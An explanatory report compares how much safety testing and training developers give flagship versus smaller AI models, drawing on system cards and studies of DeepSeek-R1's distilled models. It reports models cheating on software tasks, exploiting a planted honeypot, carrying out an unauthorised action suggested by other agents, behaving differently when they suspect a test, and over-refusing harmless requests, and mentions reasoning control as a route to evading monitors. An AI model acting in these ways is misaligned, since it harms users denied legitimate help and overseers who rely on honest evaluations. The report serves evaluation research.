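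A model's score can also misrepresent its behaviour in normal use if the model recognises the test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which tests whether models sabotage research, collected records of models doing real work to compare with its test scenarios. A model might suspect a test because the task is unusual or because the surroundings look artificial. An unusual task is less of a problem if it would make the model equally suspicious in real use. Artificial surroundings are a bigger problem, because a model could behave well in them and differently elsewhere. If more capable models are better at noticing such clues, safety scores could rise with capability even if training effort were equal and the models' goals were unchanged.

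### Why more testing can make a model look worse

Developers may also test their flagships harder, and this pushes the comparison in the opposite direction from unequal training. Suppose a flagship has 10 weaknesses and a small model has 20. Each day of red-teaming has a 10% chance of uncovering any given weakness, so after T days the expected number of discoveries is

weaknesses × (1 − 0.9^T).

Testers who spend 20 days on the flagship and 2 days on the small model will find about 8.8 weaknesses in the flagship and about 3.8 in the small model. Anyone comparing the two lists would conclude that the flagship has more than twice as many weaknesses as the small model, when it actually has half as many.

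If testing effort lowers the recorded score by *h* points per unit, and testing rises with capability at a rate of *k*, the slope becomes

b + gd − hk.

In the earlier example of three models whose capability has no effect, suppose h is 2 and k is 0.1. The recorded scores fall from 68, 80 and 92 to 64, 70 and 76, and the slope falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If k were 0.2, the recorded scores would not show any benefit from the flagship's extra training.

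Doctors know this problem from screening for blood clots. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a meta-analysis of patients with severe head injuries, compares how often hospitals found clots under different screening policies. Doctors found clots in 5.5% of patients when they looked only if they had a clinical reason, in 15.1% with a routine scan on the seventh day, and in 20.7% with scans twice a week. The two higher figures each come from a single group of patients, so differences between the groups may explain part of the rise. These figures are not evidence that scanning causes clots. *Preoperative prevalence and risk factors for thromboembolic events following tibial plateau fractures*, a study of clots after knee fractures, treats a similar comparison as one between two ways of looking for clots rather than two levels of risk.

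A fixed benchmark largely avoids this bias because every model gets the same questions and the same number of attempts. The bias is serious when developers report what their red-teamers found, or when attackers keep adapting their methods until something works. In these cases, a fair comparison needs the same testers, time and tools for each model, or at least a failure rate per attempt.

Testing can also lead to real improvements, which makes the recorded failures even harder to interpret. Hospitals that monitor infections after surgery tend to record more of them because they catch cases they used to miss. But they can also use the results to improve care. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, found two studies in which infections fell slightly with each additional year of monitoring and one that found no association. Red-teaming could have the same two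 effects, so a flagship might look worse than the smaller models in its family in a report on the first round of attacks and better in a report on the finished model.

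## What developers report about their smaller models

Developers' own documents provide good evidence that smaller models often get less testing than flagships. But they contain very little about how much safety training any model gets, and the argument's first premise is about training. The main documents are system cards, which Google calls model cards. A card often covers training effort, testing effort and deployment safeguards together.

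### Lighter testing for Claude Haiku 4.5

Haiku is Anthropic's smallest model size, below Sonnet and Opus. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic says it tested the model less than larger ones because it did not advance the frontier of capability. Haiku 4.5 got a "somewhat lighter-weight assessment" of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), most of it automated. Anthropic skipped white-box interpretability, in which researchers study the activity inside a model as well as its replies, to save that work for its most capable models. For biological weapons, Anthropic ran automated tests but no expert red-teaming and no trials of how much the model helps human participants.

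Anthropic still tested Haiku with its standard set of harmful requests, and ran the same child safety and prompt injection tests on it as on Sonnet 4.5. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads while working, such as an email or a web page.

Anthropic writes that Haiku 4.5 underwent "substantial posttraining and finetuning", including reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. This means Haiku had some safety training, but it could still have had half as much as Sonnet.

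Its scores were about as good as those of the larger models:

| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to harmful requests | 99.38% | 99.29% | 98.76% | 99.72% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 4.26% |
| Injections resisted while operating a computer, model alone | 72.2% | 78.0% | not given | not applicable |
| The same, with filters added | 92.4% | 82.6% | not given | not applicable |
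| Injections resisted in connected apps, model alone | 92.5% | 92.0% | not given | 95.5% |
| Injections resisted in command-line work, model alone | 93.4% | 96.0% | not given | 91.6% |

On harmful requests, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored too close to tell apart, since each figure has a margin of error of about 0.2 points. Opus 4.1, a larger model, did slightly worse, giving a harmful reply 1.24% of the time, compared with 0.62% for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 3.5, the oldest and least capable of the four, scored best, but it refused far too many requests, including one to list warning signs of radicalisation for worried parents.

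In the computer-use test, Haiku 4.5 was easier to hijack than Sonnet without the filters, but much harder with them on.

Standing instructions can also change how often models refuse requests. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Haiku refused 69% of malicious requests and Sonnet 67%. After Anthropic adjusted the standing instructions, Haiku refused 99% and Sonnet 96%. But Haiku then helped with 88% of the permitted security requests, while Sonnet helped with all of them.

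Anthropic used Sonnet 4.5 as an auditor in its main alignment test of Haiku 4.5. The auditor could write the target model's instructions, play the user, invent tools and their outputs, and rewind a conversation to try something else. Sonnet 4.5 also graded the 830 transcripts for behaviours such as deception, flattery and cooperation with misuse. Haiku 4.5 got the best results of any Anthropic model up to that point, slightly ahead of Sonnet 4.5.

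In about 9% of the transcripts, however, Haiku openly speculated that it was being tested. That was more than three times the rate for Opus 4.1, even after Anthropic filtered the scenarios for realism. Anthropic therefore isn't confident in fine-grained comparisons such as the one between Haiku and Sonnet. The same problem largely invalidated a separate set of scenarios in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes.

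Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that this awareness is hiding urgent problems, partly because a white-box study of the similar but larger Sonnet 4.5 had encouraging results. Haiku was tested less extensively, so Anthropic relies partly on evidence about Sonnet. That is a reasonable stopgap, but the two models could differ in whether this awareness hides problems, and Haiku voiced suspicion somewhat more often than Sonnet did.

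### Relying on the flagship's results

Google has skipped some tests for severe dangers on its smaller models and relied on results from larger ones. Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of Google's critical capability levels, the points at which a model could give serious help with, for instance, a cyberattack. Because Gemini 3 Flash was less capable, Google judged it unlikely to reach them either, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a still cheaper model, using results from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

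The reasoning is fairly sound for abilities. If the strongest model in a family can't plan a cyberattack, a weaker one probably can't either. There are exceptions, such as the small Claude Haiku 5.5, which according to Anthropic (2026) beat two larger models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, at predicting properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to design new sequences from those predictions.

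A small model that knows less chemistry than the flagship can still be more willing to answer a dangerous chemistry question, so its willingness can't be inferred from its capability. Anthropic similarly notes that a less capable model can still pose an alignment risk by behaving in ways its developer did not intend.

Google tests separately whether each model complies with harmful requests. It ran automated tests on both Flash and Flash-Lite, using text and images in several languages. Specialists from outside the development team also red-teamed both models, and both met Google's child safety thresholds.

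Google reports only how each model's safety scores changed from an earlier model in the same tier, so readers can't use the scores to compare the safety of Flash or Flash-Lite with that of Pro. Gemini 3 Flash improved on Gemini 2.5 Flash by 3.1 percentage points in the main test of unsafe text. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improved on its predecessor by 8.14 points, but its rate of unjustified refusals rose by 5.32 points.

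In August 2026 Google assessed a cheaper model separately for severe dangers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research. Experts red-teamed the model on two weapons scenarios, and some of them obtained accurate, usable information at every stage. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold, a warning level below the critical one, for both weapons and hacking. It released the model with updated safeguards.

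Google gives no reason for the change, but a likely one is that Gemini 3.7 Flash could no longer be assumed to be less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, since it was better at working out whether it was in a test. If that is the reason, a model's testing depends more on how its abilities compare with those of models the company has already tested than on its price.

Anthropic's more recent models fit this pattern. The company tested Haiku 5.5's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons with automated tests only, without the human experts and participants it uses for frontier models. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it carried over some conclusions from the larger Opus 5.5, which had not reached the higher danger thresholds. But the two models have similar scores on Anthropic's capability index, 167.93 and 169.12. When models are this close, there is less reason to assume that the smaller one has no dangerous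 ability that the larger one lacks.

More capable models also tend to get stricter safeguards. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under less strict safety and security measures than Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1, after tests indicated that it didn't need the stricter ones. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the biology filters from Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 has broader filters that also restrict some legitimate research. Companies seem to put more effort into testing and safeguards for some models because those models are more capable, but this doesn't show that they decide on safety training in the same way.

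### Three GPT-5.6 models in one card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers all three models in the family: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI rated all three "High" for both biological and cyber capability, the first time it had given a smaller model that rating in any category. The rating requires safeguards against severe misuse, so Terra and Luna needed them as well as Sol.

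| | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety scores, model alone** | | | |
| Severe biology requests handled safely | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Dual-use biology requests handled safely | 91.1% | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless biology requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| Prompt injections resisted in connected apps | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Stronger injections resisted in searches and function calls | 91.0% | 94.6% | 89.7% |
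| **Training effort** | | | |
| Training against harmful biology, chemistry and cyber content | yes | yes | yes |
| Amount of that training | not given | not given | not given |
| **Testing effort** | | | |
| Forecasts of misbehaviour from simulated use | yes | no | no |
| Test of ability to control its written reasoning | yes | yes | no |
| Outside evaluations of abilities or alignment | yes | no | no |
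| **Deployment safeguards** | | | |
| Topic filter backed by a reasoning monitor | yes | yes | yes |
| Filters that read the model's internal activity | yes | yes | no |

The flagship has no overall advantage in the scores. Terra did best on severe biology requests and on the stronger prompt injections, and Luna did best on dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful uses.

The differences in testing are much clearer. To forecast misbehaviour, OpenAI had Sol write new final replies to past conversations and counted the unacceptable ones. It did this only for Sol. The outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, also studied Sol.

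Because Sol was tested more heavily, more of its faults are on record. METR found that Sol cheated on software tasks at an unusually high rate. The UK institute recorded attempted cheating in 12% of samples from its hacking tests, and in one case Sol's activity set off a security alert in the institute's systems. The card has no comparable results for Terra or Luna, so these faults can't be used to rank the three models.

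Luna lacks one safeguard that Sol and Terra have, the classifiers that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model, which may be why it left them out of Luna, the cheapest of the three. Luna's lower capability is another possible reason.

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compared updated ChatGPT versions of Sol and Luna in more detail, with 21 scores for each model on disallowed requests, protections for teenagers, images and long conversations about mental health. Sol scored higher on 11 and Luna on 10. The biggest difference was on requests for gore, where 86.5% of Luna's replies were acceptable, compared with 76.5% of Sol's. Luna also did better on sexual content involving minors, with 96.6% to Sol's 92.2%.

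These figures make a large shortfall in Luna's refusal training unlikely, unless a smaller amount was enough. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings to match most everyday use, so Sol might still do better than Luna when both have time to reason at length.

The flagship may not always be the most commercially important model. The August update gave free users of ChatGPT a new default model, apparently Luna, while paying subscribers got Sol. A cheap model with a huge audience can badly damage a company's reputation, so OpenAI had good reason to train it carefully.

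### The gap on harder attacks

The cheaper models in the GPT-6 family did clearly worse than the flagship when attackers used jailbreaks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, on 3 September 2026. Later that month, it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one test, the company sent each model a fixed set of jailbreaks written by other AI models and recorded how often it refused to give unsafe help:

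| Subject of the jailbreak | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Jailbreaks on high-risk biology worked 2.7% of the time on Astra and 26.2% of the time on Luna. The GPT-6 models rank in the same order on every subject except cyber, where Luna did better than Sol. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse too much.

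Uneven training would produce this pattern, but Astra's greater capability could also explain the gap. OpenAI says only that Sol and Luna use the same types of data and training as Astra. It doesn't give amounts, so we can't tell from its description whether the training was uneven.

GPT-6 Luna refused far more jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous generation's flagship, although Luna is less capable in important areas. It scored lower on all four of OpenAI's tests of practical biology knowledge. On ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, Luna scored 11.6%, while Sol's highest score was 30.3%. Luna's better resistance is therefore much more likely to come from a change in training than from greater capability. OpenAI credits robustness training for Astra's high scores. The test probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had the attacking models write prompts that would defeat earlier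 GPT models. Even so, the results are better evidence that training improves safety scores than that flagships get more of that training.

Without jailbreaks, the GPT-6 models' rates of safe replies are much closer together. On severe biology requests, Astra and Sol both replied safely 99.8% of the time and Luna 98.5%. On hacking requests based on real chats, the rates were 97.0% for Astra, 95.7% for Sol and 95.1% for Luna.

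Anthropic's results are similar. In its reported tests, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, compared with 81.0% for the larger Opus 5.5. When controlling a computer, Haiku refused 82.6% of harmful tasks and Opus refused 79.5%. But on a prompt-injection benchmark that gave attackers up to 15 attempts, they succeeded against Haiku 7.1% of the time and against Opus 1.0%. Most of Haiku's remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its screen, where attacks succeeded 24.4% of the time.

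The tests have become more demanding. In 2025 Haiku 4.5 had some of the best results among 25 model variants on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. On a newer benchmark, which Gray Swan made with British and American government testers, attackers beat the same model within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but a small model may score well only because the attacks were too easy to expose its weaknesses.

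Results are less consistent in tests of how models behave when they work on their own. OpenAI planted a honeypot, a decoy that models were supposed to leave alone, in a set of difficult hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit it in 59.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7%. Sol succeeded in most of its attempts and Luna in about half, so attempts are a better guide to willingness than successes. However, a weaker model may also be less likely to see the opportunity. None of the three GPT-6 models tried to exploit the honeypot.

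In another test, models could find a message board where other AI agents seemed to suggest an unauthorised action. GPT-6 Sol carried out the action in 11% of the samples in which it found the board, while Astra and Luna never did. Luna found the board in 76% of samples, compared with at least 96% for the others.

OpenAI did not separately test whether Luna had reached the highest level of biological danger, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on the tests for the level beneath. It also did not test whether Luna could control its written reasoning, a skill that could help a model evade a monitor. In the finished product, Astra has extra monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools, while Sol and Luna have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, so this is another case of a more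 capable model getting stronger safeguards.

### Models without their own cards

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. This applied to the full-size model as well as the mini and nano versions, so it is little evidence of how OpenAI treats different sizes within a family. It does show that OpenAI could release a model without a public safety report because the model was less capable than the company's best.

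Critics also objected that GPT-5.4 Pro, one of OpenAI's top models rather than a small one, had no card of its own. In the GPT-5 family, the Pro version was the main reasoning model running with more computation. If GPT-5.4 Pro worked the same way, its refusal training would have been identical to the ordinary version's, and a separate card would have added nothing on that subject. The critics would still have had a point, because extra computation can make a model better at dangerous tasks, and a test of the ordinary version could miss that.

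A missing card is poor evidence about training, because a company can train and test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a long card about a model it has trained badly. Coverage of cheaper models has improved since GPT-4.1. The index on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and another for Luna alone dated 29 October.

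### No published training budgets

No developer appears to publish a safety-training budget for each of its models, and general descriptions don't provide that information. Anthropic uses the phrase "substantial post-training" for Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 alike, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash card refers readers to the Pro card for details of the training data.

The closest thing to a safety training budget is OpenAI's figures for automated red-teaming, which measure testing rather than training. OpenAI gave one combined total for the GPT-5.6 family. It estimates that part of Astra's red-teaming took 200,000 GPU hours, counting only the time spent running Astra and not the models attacking it. The appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna has no equivalent figure.

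Less testing could indirectly lead to less safety training. Google passes its red-teamers' findings to the team building the model, and Anthropic ran its standard safety tests throughout Haiku 4.5's training so it could step in if something went wrong. However, developers can reuse jailbreaks already found in the flagship, so a small model may benefit from tests run only on the flagship.

There is strong evidence that smaller models get lighter testing for dangerous abilities and alignment. All three companies have skipped some of these tests for smaller models or relied on results from larger ones, though a cheaper model can get a full assessment if it is capable enough, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did. For ordinary harmful requests, the tests look broadly similar across model tiers.

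It is plausible that smaller models get less safety training, but this is still a guess. Near-equal scores on ordinary requests suggest that the cheaper models from Anthropic and OpenAI get at least enough training to handle them, while the gaps on jailbreaks and prompt injections could reflect a real difference in effort. Independent tests can check these scores but can't measure how much training produced them. To settle the question, developers would need to publish how many safety examples and preference comparisons each model was trained on, and say whether any of its refusals came from distillation.

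## Safeguards in the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models

DeepSeek's R1 family is an unusually well-documented case of uneven safety training. The Chinese company gave its flagship, R1, a final training stage that included 12,000 questions meant to make it less harmful. The six smaller models it distilled from R1 had no such stage. But R1 still had weak safeguards, and in outside tests it wasn't clearly safer than the largest distilled model. The distilled models look worst when compared with ordinary chat models of the same size.

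### How DeepSeek made the six models

DeepSeek released R1, which has 671 billion parameters, in January 2025. The six models distilled from it have between 1.5 and 70 billion. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version of the R1 paper, describes how the company trained all seven. Its supplementary file describes the training data in much more detail than the system cards of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do.

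DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned V3-Base, the base model behind its ordinary chatbot V3, on a small set of long, readable worked solutions. It then used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. Third, it fine-tuned the model again on 804,745 samples. The last stage was more reinforcement learning, on general requests as well as reasoning problems. Two reward models scored replies to the general requests, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The 12,000 harmlessness questions belong to this stage, since the first round of reinforcement learning used only rewards that a fixed rule could calculate.

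The distilled models went through only the third stage of R1's training. DeepSeek took existing Qwen and Llama models and trained each for two or three passes over the same roughly 800,000 samples. It expected that reinforcement learning could improve the distilled models substantially, but left it out because its main aim was to show that distillation works.

About three-quarters of the samples used to train the distilled models are mathematics or programming. Another 178,000 or so are general requests, such as creative writing, factual questions and role-play, and DeepSeek reused some of these from V3's training. DeepSeek doesn't mention harmful requests in its description of the general samples, but V3's data may well have included some, so the distilled models may have seen refusals.

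The timing of the data collection probably contributed to the distilled models' weak safeguards. The roughly 600,000 reasoning samples came from a saved version of R1 that had been through only the first round of reinforcement learning, before its harmlessness training. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem and kept the correct ones, which is sensible for mathematics but doesn't select for cautious answers. Even with harmful prompts in the data, a developer that wanted its distilled models to inherit safety would probably need to use a later version of the teacher model.

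DeepSeek tested the distilled models on mathematics, science and programming, where distillation worked very well. The smallest model solved 28.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3%. Guo and colleagues report no safety results for any of the distilled models.

### The flagship's own safeguards

DeepSeek reports safety results for R1, which are poor when the filters are off. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, covering discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. It then combined questions from the set with jailbreak templates drawn from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o graded the replies as safe, unsafe or refused.

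| | R1 alone | R1 with filters | V3 alone | V3 with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to plain questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 17.6% | 5.3% |
| Unsafe replies to jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% | 36.4% | 2.3% |
| Refusals of jailbreaks | 1.9% | 87.3% | 8.9% | 46.5% |

The filters check the user's message against a list of keywords. If they find a match, V3 reads the conversation alongside a set of safety rules, and the system then determines whether to retract the reply. DeepSeek runs these filters on its own service and recommends that other developers build similar ones.

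R1 and V3 share a base model, so the difference between them comes from what DeepSeek did afterwards. R1 is far better at mathematics, scoring 79.8% on AIME 2024 to V3's 39.2%, but it is less safe on these safety tests. V3 may have had more safety training, or the long training on reasoning may have weakened R1's refusals. Guo and colleagues don't give a figure for V3's safety training, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

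DeepSeek's results on HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Ren and colleagues also used, show a similar gap. On their own, R1 scored 35.0 out of 100 for safety and V3 scored 67.0. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of well-known songs. If that is the main cause, the score exaggerates the danger, since reproducing lyrics is far less harmful than explaining how to make a weapon. But copyright can't be the whole problem, because R1 also did badly on DeepSeek's own jailbreaks. Researchers at a Cisco subsidiary and the University of Pennsylvania got an even worse result. All 50 of the HarmBench prompts they tried on R1 worked, according to *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025).

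### Llama 3.3 70B before and after distillation

The most informative test of a distilled model compares it with the model DeepSeek made it from. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for the 70-billion-parameter distilled model, which DeepSeek made from Meta's chat model Llama 3.3 70B. The two models have the same size, pre-training and chat training from Meta. They differ only in DeepSeek's fine-tuning, so model size can't explain a difference in their scores.

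Distillation was meant to improve the model's reasoning, so the comparison holds size fixed but not capability.

The team used several sets of harmful requests. AirBench has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The MITRE test has 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, and the code-interpreter test has 500 attempts to get a model to run malicious code or break out of its restricted environment. In 200 phishing conversations, the tested model had instructions to trick another model into giving away information or running malware. The table also covers R1 and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Higher numbers are better in every row.

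| | Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled 70B | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench, safe replies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% | 70.1% |
| MITRE, safe replies | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% | 80.9% |
| Code interpreter, safe replies | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% | 95.4% |
| Phishing, conversations with no attack | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Jailbreaks resisted | 17.9% | 25.4% | 26.1% | 43.4% |
| Prompt injections resisted | 74.9% | 61.0% | 59.8% | 84.5% |
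| Harmless requests answered in full | 96.8% | 94.8% | 96.0% | 92.8% |

The fall on the code-interpreter test is large, and the one on AirBench is clear because AirBench has so many prompts. The MITRE result is weaker evidence, because the difference is only about 18 of the 377 requests and could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues write that distillation made safety worse in all their tests, but in their jailbreak test the student resisted about 7 points more of the jailbreaks than Llama did, although both models failed to resist most of them.

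The losses also varied by category within AirBench. The distilled model was more than 20 points less safe than Llama in some categories, including security risks, but 11 points safer on hate and toxic language. On prompt injection, the distilled model did worse only when the attack came directly from the user. Attacks hidden in other material succeeded against each model 58.18% of the time.

The student was less safe than Llama on most of the tests with harmful requests, but it was no more willing to answer harmless ones. It refused or partly refused 5.2% of the harmless requests, compared with 3.2% for Llama, a difference of only five questions. These results don't support the idea that distillation simply made the model more willing to answer everything.

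A count of unsafe replies also doesn't measure how useful those replies are to an attacker. When both models in a pair answered an AirBench question unsafely, the reasoning model's answer was generally more detailed and rated more helpful. In the phishing test, an automated grader scored the models' persuasion and other manipulative skills, giving averages of 1.61 out of 5 for Llama, 1.96 for the student and 2.89 for R1. Two models with the same attack success rate can therefore pose different risks, and greater capability could plausibly make a model more dangerous even if its refusals don't change.

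A model's written reasoning can reveal harmful material. The distilled model's final answers on AirBench were safe 46.0% of the time, but its reasoning was safe only 40.4%. In one reply from the R1 family, the reasoning went through ways to break into a computer network before stating that this was illegal, and the model then declined. A user who can read the reasoning gets the information despite the refusal.

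R1 is not consistently safer than its student. It did better on AirBench and the code-interpreter test but much worse on MITRE, and the two are nearly level on jailbreaks and prompt injection. These results show no clear advantage from R1's extra harmlessness training. However, the student started with Meta's safety training, so these results don't compare R1 with a model that had none.

o3-mini was the safest model on every harmful test, despite belonging to a cheaper tier. Being a small model evidently doesn't condemn a model to weak safeguards, and the choice of developer seems to have mattered more than the choice of tier. OpenAI's filters may have contributed to its scores, since Zhou and colleagues couldn't see which safety mechanisms were at work.

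These results partly conflict with DeepSeek's tests, in which R1 was much easier to jailbreak than V3. In this study R1 was slightly harder to jailbreak, with attacks succeeding 73.9% of the time on R1 and 84.6% on V3. The two sets of tests used different jailbreaks and grading instructions. The choice of jailbreaks can change which of two models ranks as more resistant, so a single figure from a developer may not be representative.

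### Six pairs tested in Chinese

Zhang and colleagues at the telecommunications company China Unicom tested all six distilled models and compared each with a chat model of the same size and family. Their Chinese-language benchmark, CHiSafetyBench, has two parts. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can identify risky content, and risky questions test whether it refuses to answer.

| Size and family | Risks identified, chat model | Risks identified, student | Risky questions refused, chat model | Risky questions refused, student | Harmful replies, chat model | Harmful replies, student |
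|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, Qwen Math | 51.50% | 54.44% | 58.96% | 58.96% | 15.77% | 7.13% |
| 7B, Qwen Math | 70.01% | 66.50% | 64.15% | 60.48% | 7.13% | 3.02% |
| 8B, Llama | 69.18% | 76.45% | 60.69% | 59.40% | 3.67% | 3.02% |
| 14B, Qwen | 91.64% | 81.88% | 63.93% | 59.40% | 0.00% | 1.30% |
| 32B, Qwen | 87.68% | 82.13% | 63.71% | 62.85% | 0.00% | 0.86% |
| 70B, Llama | 87.43% | 82.58% | 52.48% | 55.08% | 6.91% | 3.46% |

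The distilled models identified risks less accurately than their chat counterparts in four pairs and more accurately in two. Accuracy fell most in the 14B pair, by nearly 10 points, and rose most in the 8B Llama pair. Zhang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's data, much of which is in Chinese, made up for Llama's lack of Chinese pre-training. That would be a gain in language ability rather than in safety. Better language ability could also explain why the mathematical 1.5B model improved, since it started out so weak that almost any general training might have helped.

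Refusals changed much less. The percentages are consistent with a test of 463 questions, which is small enough that the largest fall, 4.53 points, could be chance. A third measure, the share of replies that handle a risky question responsibly, fell more clearly, by about 13 points in both the 7B and 14B pairs. Harmful replies became less common in four pairs. They rose only in the 14B and 32B pairs, from none in the chat models to six and four, respectively, in the distilled models.

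Someone who read only the first measure would say that distillation usually damages safety. The harmful replies alone would suggest that it usually helps.

The choice of measure also determines whether bigger students look safer. Their accuracy at identifying risks rises with each increase in size, from 54.44% for the smallest to 82.58% for the largest, giving a rank correlation of 1. Their refusal rates stay between 55% and 63%, and the largest student has the lowest rate. The rank correlation between size and refusal rate is about −0.06. Like TruthfulQA, the risk-identification questions partly test knowledge, which favours bigger models.

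Among the six distilled models, the capability-like score rose with size, but the refusal rate did not. This contrast is more interesting than it would be among models chosen at random, because all six were trained on the same 800,000 samples from DeepSeek. However, six models is a very small sample, and their starting points differed. Two had specialised in mathematics, and one had already been through Meta's chat training.

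The benchmark should also be treated with some caution because China Unicom's researchers developed it themselves. One of its categories is inciting separatism, so a good score depends partly on Chinese ideas about what a chatbot should refuse. Discrimination was the weakest area for the students. All six were worse than their chat models at identifying it, and the 7B student's accuracy fell from 61.52% to 36.09%. Yet in the English tests, the 70B student did better than Llama on hate and toxic language. Differences in language and question type could both be responsible for the disagreement.

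### Missing training or lost training

A student's safeguards may be weaker because DeepSeek failed to add safety training after distillation, or because distillation erased safety training the model already had. Zhou and colleagues raise both possibilities. They suggest that the R1 models received too little safety training and that fine-tuning accidentally damaged the student's safeguards.

Erosion is possible because fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce refusals. In ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers, the quantity that training reduces is

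L = −Σ ln p(w),

where the sum runs over the tokens *w* of a sample answer and p(w) is the probability that the model gives each one. If the data contains no harmful requests, nothing in L depends on how the model would answer them. Its refusals can get worse while the training figures look excellent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chat model refuses a certain request 90% of the time. The odds of a refusal are then 9 to 1. If training on worked solutions happens to make a helpful opening ten times likelier relative to a refusal, the odds drop to 0.9 to 1 and the model refuses about 47% of the time. No one needs to have shown it a harmful answer. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues (2023), whose title states the problem plainly: *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*

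Distillation may weaken safeguards specifically by changing how the model refuses. An ordinary chat model such as Llama usually refuses straight away. R1 and its student usually refuse only if their written reasoning raises a safety concern and concludes that the request is unacceptable. Distillation trained the student to open with a long stretch of problem-solving, learned mostly from mathematics and code, where declining to answer is never the right solution. This may leave it fewer chances to refuse immediately, as it did before. In some failed cases, R1's reasoning identified the danger but the model complied anyway. In others, a jailbreak led it to dismiss the concern, or the concern never came up.

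Erosion of safety training can't explain all six pairs, though. DeepSeek's list of starting models includes only one chat model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The other five students began as base models, such as Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, which lacked the full chat and safety training of their Instruct versions. Zhang and colleagues treat the Instruct versions as the starting point for every student, but DeepSeek's list is the better source because DeepSeek trained the students.

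This changes what five of the six comparisons mean. For the 14B pair, Alibaba, which develops Qwen, turned the base model into a chat model, and DeepSeek separately turned the same base model into a reasoning student. The student was not built from the chat model, which scored 91.64%, so a lower score for the student is not a drop from that level. If the student is less safe, the natural explanation is that it never had the safety training the chat model got.

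Distillation could plausibly have eroded the original Llama's safeguards in the 70B student. The English results fit this explanation reasonably well, but the Chinese results support it less. In Chinese, the student identified risks less accurately than the original Llama, but it refused slightly more risky questions and gave half as many harmful replies. The new training may have weakened some English safeguards while improving the model's handling of Chinese, though this is little more than a guess with only one pair of this kind to compare.

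Researchers could separate the two explanations with fairly little compute by fine-tuning both the base and Instruct versions of Llama 8B on the same 800,000 samples, then comparing their refusals with those of the original Instruct model. If the fine-tuned Instruct model refused more often than the fine-tuned base model, some of its safety training must have survived. If both refused equally rarely, the distillation would have erased the safety training Meta had added.

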